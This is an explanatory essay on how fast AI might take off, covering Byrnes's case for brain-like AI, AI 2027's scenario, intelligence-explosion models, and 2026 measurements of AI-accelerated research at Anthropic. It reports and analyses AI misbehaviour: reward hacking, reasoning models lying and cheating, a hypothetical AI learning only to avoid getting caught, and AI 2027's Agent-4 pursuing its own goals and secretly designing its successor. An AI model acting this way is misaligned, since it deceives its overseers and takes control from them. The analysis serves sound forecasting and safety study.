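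Byrnes is unsure of his dates. He would not rule out 2030, because the field went from having no LLMs to GPT-4 in the five years after 2018, and had to build huge data centres and train thousands of experts along the way. One commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better kind of AI within the next 5 or 10 years, since neuroscience is an old field and has not yet found the brain's algorithm. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues instead that needing a new kind of AI does not put AGI far in the future, because the timing depends on how new it has to be. Its list of landmarks on the way to modern LLMs begins with the neural networks of the 1950s, but the last three (the transformer, chatbots trained on human feedback, and step-by-step reasoning) all came between 2017 and 2024. If the missing idea is about as big as one of those, it could be only a few years away,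 though Byrnes expects a larger change.

### A sharp takeoff without self-improvement

In Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, the jump came from an AI redesigning itself. Byrnes thinks this would happen too late to matter much. An AI would need general competence to be excellent at AI research, and that competence would make it excellent at everything else too, so the surprising part of the jump would be over by then. In terms of Bostrom's formula, Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff because the new AI would be easy to improve, even if the effort going into it did not increase.

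He thinks it would be easy to improve because the hard part comes earlier. LLMs become useful quickly by imitating human writing, but he thought in 2025 that existing human knowledge set a natural ceiling for them. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Byrnes says that getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, and making it far better than any human took very little more. Because LLMs can already do so much, hardly anyone would notice a brain-like AI until it could do things they can't. By then, Byrnes argues, it would have overcome nearly every obstacle to superintelligence. A single training run might take it past LLMs and on to superintelligence in the same week.

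Developers could then make many easy improvements, such as adding neurons, speeding the program up, copying it, letting the copies share what they learn, and making it more interested in ideas than in gossip. Byrnes compares the result to a million very fast, telepathic copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. They would not know everything. They might have to study cryptocurrency for a day, for example, which at their speed would be months or years of thought, but they would then understand it better than any human expert.

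Christiano's view of takeoff suggests that developers could speed up and copy a brain-like AI while it was still worse than a human, to make up for its faults, so it would become useful earlier and improve more gradually. Byrnes answers that something must still keep the AI from superintelligence in the meantime. He thinks anyone who expects a smooth takeoff should be able to name a missing ingredient that wouldn't stop the AI from being impressive, but would keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. If developers did get stuck, he expects them to find help in the roughly 100,000 papers that neuroscientists have written about the brain's details, which would be much easier to use once somebody understood in outline how the brain works.

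People could also choose to go slowly, but only if one group was far ahead and kept its method secret. Byrnes thinks going slowly would gain months at best. He expects superintelligence to arrive while the developers are still testing, before they have sold anything, in a world that has not gone through the economic upheaval Christiano predicts. He therefore also thinks it would be hard to prevent some AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

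### Why the new AI would be indifferent to people

Byrnes agrees with most of his colleagues that the LLMs of 2025 were not secretly plotting against anyone. He attributes this to how they imitate. When the next word in a human's text is "thanks", training makes the LLM more likely to write "thanks" in a similar place. Training turns what the LLM observes directly into what it does, without any wish to imitate. People copy others only when something makes them want to. They are more likely to take up skateboarding if they see an admired friend doing it, and less likely if they see an enemy doing it.

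Byrnes illustrates how much of LLMs' ability comes from imitation with the example of a difficult mathematical proof. A model that has learned nothing might produce the right answer with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Imitating human text raises this to 0.1 percent, training on human or AI feedback to 1 percent, and training on problems with checkable answers to 30 percent. He admits that he partly made these numbers up. On a logarithmic scale, imitation accounts for about 95 percent of the improvement. But that scale favors his argument, since a model that is right once in a thousand attempts would be of little use to a mathematician.

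People who behave kindly in ordinary writing seldom turn out to be preparing a betrayal, so an LLM that imitates them is mostly harmless too. Later training on human feedback removes rude and incoherent answers, but raters cannot tell sincere good behaviour from good behaviour that would end at the first opportunity, so Byrnes thinks it leaves their proportions unchanged. Training on checkable problems rewards success by any means, so Byrnes expects it to make scheming more common. He cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier LLMs did.

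A brain-like AI would start from reinforcement learning rather than imitation. A piece of code called the reward function would score what happens, and the AI would learn to make plans that score well. Byrnes asks readers to imagine watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer without social instincts would learn what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but would have no reason to join the queue unless the observer already liked ice cream, and no reason to care whether Ahmed gets any. Hunters can similarly understand an animal's wishes very well without sharing them. Most people feel some pull towards fitting in and sympathising, which Byrnes attributes to particular instincts that evolution built into the brain. A machine would lack these instincts unless somebody put them there.

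Nobody knows how to write a reward function that does so. AI programs have often earned their reward in ways their makers did not want, such as pausing a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests that a more capable AI rewarded for human happiness might drug people by force, and that a penalty for lying might teach it only to avoid getting caught. Thorstad objected that an agent need not do everything that would bring it power, because it may care about other things too. Byrnes gives a reason those other concerns might be missing, but it applies only to an AI that learns from reward rather than imitation.

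Testing and supervision would also be difficult, because a brain-like AI would keep learning while it worked. Its motives might change as it discovered new options. If one of its decisions rested on six months of experience running a company, a weaker AI supervising it could not judge that decision without going through those six months too.

Byrnes does not think that sticking to LLMs would avoid the danger. If LLMs keep relying on imitation, he expects them to fall short of superintelligence and some other kind of AI to reach it. If developers do make LLMs superintelligent, he expects them to do it by making the models pursue goals by any effective means, which would remove what had kept them harmless. A commenter objected that an LLM built on imitation might keep human-like goals as it became more capable.

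In reply, Byrnes imagined millions of LLMs shut in a virtual world for thousands of years. To progress as humanity has, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that they would have to choose by results, and that over the centuries this would dilute what they had learned from human text. The commenter answered that people choose ideas by results too, and their social instincts keep them from becoming ruthless. But genes rebuild those instincts in every new child, whereas nothing comparable would restore an LLM's original habits unless its makers arranged for it.

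Byrnes reluctantly put the probability of doom at 90 percent in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*. Even so, he thinks the technical problem is easier than Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, which shaped human drives only indirectly and then had no control over what people did with them. Byrnes expects programmers to write an AI's basic drives themselves, which removes the first of these two steps where things can go wrong. The human brain also shows that a solution exists. Byrnes guesses that its capacity for compassion and for following norms amounts to dozens or hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what they are.

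He also thinks that a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as what it achieves, like a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend. Such an AI might take power and then hand it to some human institution, so its makers would not need to get its values exactly right. Byrnes originally wrote that Yudkowsky expects advanced AIs to care only about future outcomes. After a commenter objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed this, Byrnes added a note saying he might have misread Yudkowsky.

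### Whether weaker versions would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes at length. He thinks Christiano's argument also applies to brain-like AI. The first versions would lack some of the brain's tricks, but developers could make up for this by running them in the huge data centres built for LLMs or combining them with LLMs. He therefore expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

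This also gives Byrnes the bottleneck he asked for. At first the new method might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain to match a top expert. Reducing that figure would take a lot of research, and until then progress would depend on how fast people could obtain more chips. Greenblatt adds that a simple idea can take a long time to work out. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, which took many years to develop. He also reads the history of Go differently from Byrnes. Go programs spent years within the range of human ability, and he estimates from AlphaZero's predecessor that going from a skilled player to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If the skilled version ran on ten chips, a large company could easily obtain 300 times as many, so this estimate counts against Byrnes only if the first good versions need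 far more than ten chips.

Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well. His claim covers only the period from when such an AI first does impressive things that LLMs cannot do until it reaches superintelligence. He thinks an AI with important parts missing would not yet outdo LLMs. He also doubts that adding imitation would help. In his example, if a device in Alice's head made her repeat whatever Bob said in the same situation, she would no longer stop to ask him what he meant, and would probably learn less. Greenblatt answered that LLMs get much more from their data than this example suggests. For instance, training on a random collection of computer programs makes them better at many other tasks.

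Another commenter supposed that the brain depends on about twenty innovations. Evolution proceeds by small steps, so each innovation must have been useful when it appeared, and a developer who had found the first few might already have a valuable AI and need years to find the rest. Somebody else pointed out that engineers developed the modern steam engine from cruder ones, but a person who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years requires the development of brain-like AI to go something like copying the engine. Too little is known about the cortex to settle this, but companies would pay large sums for a partly working version, which makes it more likely that somebody would find a use for one.

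Before LLMs, much of the excitement in AI was about programs such as DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play games through reinforcement learning. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 2*, Greenblatt says that the shift from these programs to LLMs, the last big change of method in AI, did not greatly disrupt the trends in benchmark scores and similar measures. He expects any shift back towards reinforcement learning to be gradual too, with LLMs as a component of the new systems.

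Better LLMs both strengthen and weaken this argument. As Byrnes says, they raise the standard that a brain-like AI has to meet before anyone notices it, which leaves a shorter distance from that point to superintelligence. But the brain-like AI will also arrive in a world that already has very capable AI, and so has had more reason to prepare.

### How far the brain supports him

Some critics doubt that anything like a brain would fit on one chip. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If an AI needs a one-byte number for each synapse, it needs 100 trillion bytes of memory. That would fill about 3,000 of the best consumer graphics cards, or 1,250 H100s costing tens of millions of dollars. Far fewer groups could then build such an AI, although the hardware would still be small next to the data centres of the leading AI companies.

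The algorithm may need much less memory, because nobody knows how much information a synapse holds. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so to fill 100 trillion bytes the brain would have had to store 100,000 bytes every second, which seems far more than anyone remembers. Another commenter raised a different difficulty, arguing that a brain needs many long-distance connections between neurons and that today's chips simulate these poorly.

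Several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as it does but not much better. They also learn by predicting text, so their results suggest that changing the network gains little if the method of learning stays the same. One reader concluded more broadly that all of them share the same bottleneck and that most progress comes from scale. That seems to count against a hidden, better algorithm, but Byrnes wants to replace the method of learning, which these designs kept.

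Several readers also found the brain an odd example of a simple core of intelligence, since it looks much messier than an LLM. Byrnes thinks people overstate its complexity, and the genome does limit it. One commenter estimated that about a megabyte of genetic code describes the brain, roughly as much text as a long novel. That is short enough for people to understand one day, but still much longer than the core algorithm of an LLM. A short algorithm may also take a very long time to find, as decades of unsuccessful research on the cortex have shown. The size of the genome is therefore good evidence that a compact algorithm exists, but weak evidence that researchers would need only 30 person-years to finish it once it started to look promising.

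### What the history of LLMs suggests

In 2026 Byrnes looked for evidence on this last point in the history of LLMs. Some people think researchers soon get nearly all the performance from a new method that their data and hardware allow. Others expect thousands of person-years of small improvements, which together make the method many orders of magnitude more efficient. Byrnes leans towards the first view, and his short path to superintelligence depends on it. The best-known figures seem to support the second. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train an LLM to a given standard halves about every eight months.

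In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that such figures are misleading. He thinks that since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have probably made training less than ten times as efficient, a gain of about 30 percent a year. He relies on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from a small model to see how much worse it became, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the switch from older networks to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the model. Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising for years after a single invention just because companies build bigger models.

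Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small LLM that costs $73 to train and does as well as OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He suggests that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6 in this 600-fold drop in cost, better data a factor of 8, better learning algorithms a factor of 5, and code that uses the chips more fully a factor of 2.5. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, so they show only that his account is possible.

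Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the computing power needed to match an earlier model's abilities fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. MIRI includes the later stages of training, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as well as better algorithms. Byrnes leaves data out because he does not expect a brain-like AI to depend on it. A commenter also listed many recent innovations that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including one that might double efficiency by itself. Byrnes raised his estimate after such criticism.

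Even if Byrnes's numbers are right, they give his argument little support. Many past improvements to LLMs, like the transformer, were what Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls "scale-dependent", meaning that they help more when there is more computing power. A new algorithm of this kind might look ordinary on ten chips and first show its strength in a large data centre, as Greenblatt expects. Byrnes calls the comparison with LLMs fairly weak evidence, but he has not changed his mind. In July 2026 he added a note to the original essay saying that, to the extent that LLMs needed a long series of improvements, it was because they rely on data and computing power in a way that brain-like AI would not.

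### Language models and new ideas

In 2025, Byrnes did not defend his basic premise, that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, but wrote that everyone would probably find out soon whether it was true. By the time he spoke to Shapira, he had stopped saying that LLMs would "plateau", because they could keep improving in some respects, as chess programs have, without ever matching people in others. He admitted some surprise at how much they could do, but he still expected them to struggle more the further a task was from anything in their training data. He did not think they could wipe out humanity and then run the world by themselves.

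He explained why in a discussion of his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026). Suppose that developers train an LLM on text with all linear algebra removed, and then show it some textbooks on the subject. Byrnes predicts that it would fail at hard problems whose solutions are not in the books. The ideas in linear algebra depend on one another, and a student needs weeks to absorb them. Her brain changes as she studies, so a page she could not follow at first may make sense a month later. An LLM's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change while it reads. It can write notes to itself, but it has only a fixed number of steps before each new word in which to make sense of the books and the notes together.

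A commenter replied that the notes get round this limit, because the model can work out an idea, write it down in a form it can easily read, and start from there the next time. He agreed that current models do this badly, but thought further training could improve them. Nobody has carried out the experiment.

AI companies are trying to remove the limitation. The news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks continual learning may be easier than it looks, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* more modestly forecasts that better notes and longer memories will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI published a way to turn a document directly into small changes to an LLM's weights. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning.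 If one of these methods succeeded, his premise about LLMs would be in doubt, but he would also expect the resulting models to be more dangerous, because they would change as they learned.

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a rich prize does not guarantee a quick discovery. An AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis in November 2026, but his point still stands, because mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years, the last 26 of them with a million dollars on offer.

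The proof also does not show that LLMs can learn in the way Byrnes has in mind. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so an AI can practise on huge numbers of problems and discard its failures, but there is no such check for founding a company. The AI could also draw on everything that mathematicians had written about prime numbers. An earlier proof by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro likewise built on old material. It proved a theorem in number theory by abandoning an approach that researchers had followed since a 1935 paper by Paul Erdős, but the function it used instead was already familiar. Byrnes cares about a harder test, which is whether an AI can invent a whole field, as people once invented linear algebra.

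But Byrnes set the ceiling too low, at existing human knowledge. He also expected LLMs to help in the search for a new kind of AI only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. Systems that can help settle the most famous open problem in mathematics can do more than that, and companies can also use them to research learning algorithms. Byrnes based his minimum of five years on the pace of research in 2025, so it now looks too long if the algorithm exists.

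Byrnes considered whether AI would find the new method. He doubted it, and said he might not care even if it did, because he was concerned with what happened after the method was found. But AI's involvement would affect who found it first, because the companies with the best automated AI researchers and the most chips to run them on would have a large advantage over a small group in a basement.

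## A takeoff inside a large company: AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known account of a takeoff inside a large AI company is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025). The scenario follows a fictional American firm called OpenBrain until it has a superintelligence in December 2027. To write it, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors extrapolated trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, and ran about 25 tabletop exercises. OpenBrain trains better and better LLMs, sets them to work on AI research, and uses their discoveries to train the next ones, whereas Byrnes's small group stumbles on a neglected kind of algorithm.

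### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

The last column of the table shows how many weeks of ordinary progress in algorithms OpenBrain makes in one week with its AIs' help.

| Date in the scenario | Newest AI | Ability | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Programs well under close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Runs experiments almost as well as top experts, but chooses them less well | 3 |
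| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Programs better than any human, and much faster | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 |

AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, which grows no faster than before. The tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress in June therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

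OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret, partly because it might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. Chinese spies steal it in February 2027. OpenBrain then uses thousands of copies of Agent-2 to help find two major improvements. One lets the AI reason in long lists of numbers, which carry much more information than the written words it used before. The other is a training cycle in which OpenBrain lets an AI use a lot of computation on a problem, then trains a new model to reach the best answers quickly. OpenBrain can then repeat the cycle with the new model. These improvements produce Agent-3, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed.

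By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human thinking speed. Their training has mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and they have developed goals of gaining knowledge and influence rather than the goals OpenBrain intended. Researchers find signs of this, and one leaks a memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind. In one of AI 2027's endings, the committee votes to continue, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 becomes superintelligent and later makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. In another ending, the committee slows down and people stay in control.

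AI 2027 dates the later steps by estimating how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI, and then how much AI would speed them up. A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects, who found the scenario aggressive but plausible, thought that people alone might need about five years to get from an AI that automates programming to one that automates all AI research. The scenario allows five months, from March to August 2027. Fitting five years of work into that time requires an average speed-up of 12, which is between OpenBrain's 4 in March and 25 in August. AI 2027 says the real process could easily be five times slower or faster.

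### Data centres instead of a basement

OpenBrain needs far more hardware than the basement projects of Yudkowsky and Byrnes. In 2025 it trains a model called Agent-0 with 10²⁷ operations, 50 times as many as GPT-4 took and about 200,000 times as many as Byrnes's ten chips would perform in two weeks. By the end of 2026 it spends $40 billion a year on computing and needs up to six gigawatts of power, and by August 2027 it has a fifth of the world's computing power for AI. Even Agent-4 is about 4,000 times less efficient than the human brain.

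*AI 2027* also assumes far more research than Byrnes does. Its 300,000 copies, running at 50 times human speed, do about 15 million person-years of work a year. Byrnes's figure for the whole step to superintelligence is 30 person-years. The copies can therefore make improvements that are much harder to discover than the ones Byrnes expects.

A company can't completely hide a project of this size. Governments can see large data centres, cut off the supply of chips or put officials in charge. In the scenario, the American government joins OpenBrain's management. But outsiders know little about the company's work. The public first hears of Agent-4 from the leaked memo in October 2027, about two months before superintelligence.

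### Whether progress would feed on itself

A "software intelligence explosion" is a takeoff in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms fast enough to speed up progress without new hardware. Whether one happens depends on r, the number of times software ability doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Ability can mean how much useful work an AI gets out of a fixed set of chips, so software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips.

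Suppose r is 1.2. Each doubling of ability then takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before, because ideas get harder to find, but after each doubling the AIs work twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 0.89 times as long (1.78 ÷ 2), and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the research needed grows faster than the AIs' capacity to do it, and progress slows down. In the growth equation dI/dt = I^a, an r above 1 corresponds to an a above 1.

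The next table assumes that AI does all AI research and that the first doubling takes one month, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of eight months for recent years.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 months |
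| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 3.6 | 1.21 times | 0.61 times | 2.5 months |

Ten doublings multiply ability by about a thousand. If algorithms have recently doubled in efficiency every eight months and extra hardware has contributed as much again, ten doublings take a little over three years of ordinary progress. With an r of 1.2, they would take about half a year.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 for r at the point where AI can do all AI research. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 included values below 1, at which progress would slow down. They put the chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year at about 60 percent, and the chance that more than ten years of progress would at about 20 percent.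 These estimates apply only after full automation and do not cover when it will happen.

Acceleration must also end eventually, because there is a limit to what a given chip can do. *AI 2027* gives the example of a field where human researchers would run out of improvements in five to ten years. With progress a hundred times faster, AI would run out in 18 to 37 days. The cost of training a model of a given standard might halve only five to ten times before progress levelled off. A sharp takeoff could therefore stop well short of the godlike machines that some accounts describe. But if it starts with an AI as good as the best human researchers, even a few years' worth of progress could be enough for superintelligence.

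### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea works without training a model, which takes chips. The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that a million automated researchers would mostly be waiting for the same limited number of experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Suppose that half of every research project is spent waiting for results and that nothing can shorten the wait. By Amdahl's law, thinking infinitely fast would then only double the pace. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a model by Ryan Greenblatt, which assumes that thought and experiments can replace each other more easily. In this model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With a fixed number of chips, ten times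 as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it about 45 times as fast.

Even on Greenblatt's more favourable assumption, a limited supply of chips makes acceleration harder. In the past, companies bought more chips as they hired more researchers. Suppose that doubling both has produced 1.5 doublings of software. Doubling labour alone would then produce only 0.55 times as many, or about 0.8, and progress would slow. If doubling both has produced 2.5 doublings, doubling labour alone would produce about 1.4, and progress would accelerate. Records of past progress are consistent with both results, because the two inputs grew together.

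*AI 2027* replies that more intelligent researchers get more out of the same chips. About half of the gains in AI since 2020 came from better algorithms, and a better algorithm also lets many experiments run on less computing power. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but people found those algorithms while the supply of chips was growing quickly, and nobody knows how many they would have found without the new chips.

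AI 2027 allows for a shortage of experiments, so it does not assume that progress rises in proportion to the amount of research labor. Agent-4 does 15 million person-years of work a year, about 5,000 times what a company of 3,000 people could do, but speeds up algorithmic progress only 50-fold. Greenblatt's formula would give a speed-up of more than 100-fold. The scenario's estimate may still be too optimistic.

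### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

By 2026 Anthropic had begun to publish figures on how much of its research AI was doing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported the company's claim that its model Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

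These figures measure the amount of code, which can grow much faster than its usefulness. Anthropic itself called the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Engineers still have to direct and review the work, and The Next Web reported that human review had become the bottleneck, an example of Amdahl's law. But a large increase in code probably means some increase in research. Kwa (2026), of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated that eight times as much code of the old quality would make a researcher more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

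Anthropic also tried to measure how much of the research itself Claude was doing. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the resulting index, and the Chinese news site IT之家 explained the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories within a larger tree. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI does the work entirely alone).

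By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

The rise since February is too large to dismiss as a small error in the ratings. Still, Claude was rating its own contribution, and a task can change category when a person who used to guide it closely starts only checking it. The index also doesn't measure whether the remaining 74 percent is harder. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be ten times as fast, far less than the 50-fold speed-up of Agent-4.

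### An outside estimate of the acceleration

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for the effect of all this on the company's models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

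The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their recorded scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

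METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress for a while even if people do all the research, which supports METR's caution about other causes.

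Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. Tadepalli objects that experiments use computing power too. A company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy them more chips, and he calculates that, after allowing for this, AI deserves less than half the credit for the change. The objection matters a great deal for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI would have to keep speeding up research without more chips.

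Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic, citing the risk of helping competitors, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes the reasons for the 80 percent figure. METR saw the evidence, took no payment, and was free to publish its main conclusions, so its judgment deserves more weight than a company's account of itself. But researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

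### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. Progress comes from training computation and from better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
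2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If both matter equally and only labour gets faster, labour must speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the necessary speed-up is perhaps 10 times.

Cotra uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that researchers get through ten days' work in a day, as if everything they did went ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which fits her estimate, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

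Other estimates of the labour needed differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) guesses that a fivefold speedup in labour would be enough to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic had suggested that it would take a speedup of roughly 40 times, about ten times the gain it was then observing. The higher the true figure, the harder it is to explain the acceleration by AI's help alone, and the more likely that extra experiments or new training methods contributed.

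Because ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to speed up the researchers more and more just to keep progress at double the old rate. Progress would gradually slow again if that speedup stopped growing. If the speedup grows faster than ideas get harder to find, progress will exceed double the old rate, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year.

### The forecasts return to 2027

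*AI 2027* depicts superintelligence arriving in 2027, which its forecasters considered the single most likely year, although their median estimates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning about four in five possible futures would be slower. In July 2025 the forecasters pushed their median date for an AI that automates programming back by a year and a half.

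In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July. At 65 percent, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI was speeding up research by only 17 percent of the predicted amount, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. The shortfall in research speedup was a serious weakness because the whole scenario depends on it.

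The forecasts then moved closer again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

METR's report changed them much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the report that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, such a speed-up by November had less than a 4 percent chance.

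All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development. At that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given such an AI only even odds of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

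They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 (median) |

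The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of the methods rely on data from the same company. The 1.7 figure combines METR's two main estimates, a 0.9 increase and an 80 percent share of it due to AI, which together add about 0.7 to a baseline of 1. If the increase were 0.4, as METR found when it included other developers, and AI's share were still 80 percent, AI would be multiplying the speed of progress by only about 1.3. With the 0.9 increase and Tadepalli's share of less than half, the figure would be below 1.45. A group that had thought 1.7 very unlikely three months earlier might reasonably have given these lower figures more weight.

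The straight-line method, however, does not assume further acceleration. If it is right, AI could replace human AI researchers in 2027 even if r is below 1. A high r would mainly affect what came next, including whether superintelligence followed within months or took several more years. Lifland and colleagues mention a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if a software intelligence explosion happens.

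METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But its evidence came mostly from well-specified tasks, and research also depends on judging which problems are worth working on, where mistakes may take months to show. If the Epoch index rose at three or four times its old rate in 2027, without a matching increase in chips for experiments, that would be strong evidence that AI research had begun to accelerate itself. But that evidence might come late. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

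## When a lead becomes decisive: the American nuclear monopoly and other tests

If AI starts to speed up AI research, it may do so at several companies at once, with the leader only months ahead of the next. Whether the leader could take control of the world depends on what it can do in those months.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* starts by comparing the length of a takeoff with the usual lag between rival projects. The shorter the takeoff, the less likely a second project is to begin its own takeoff before the first project has finished.

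### How far apart rivals usually are

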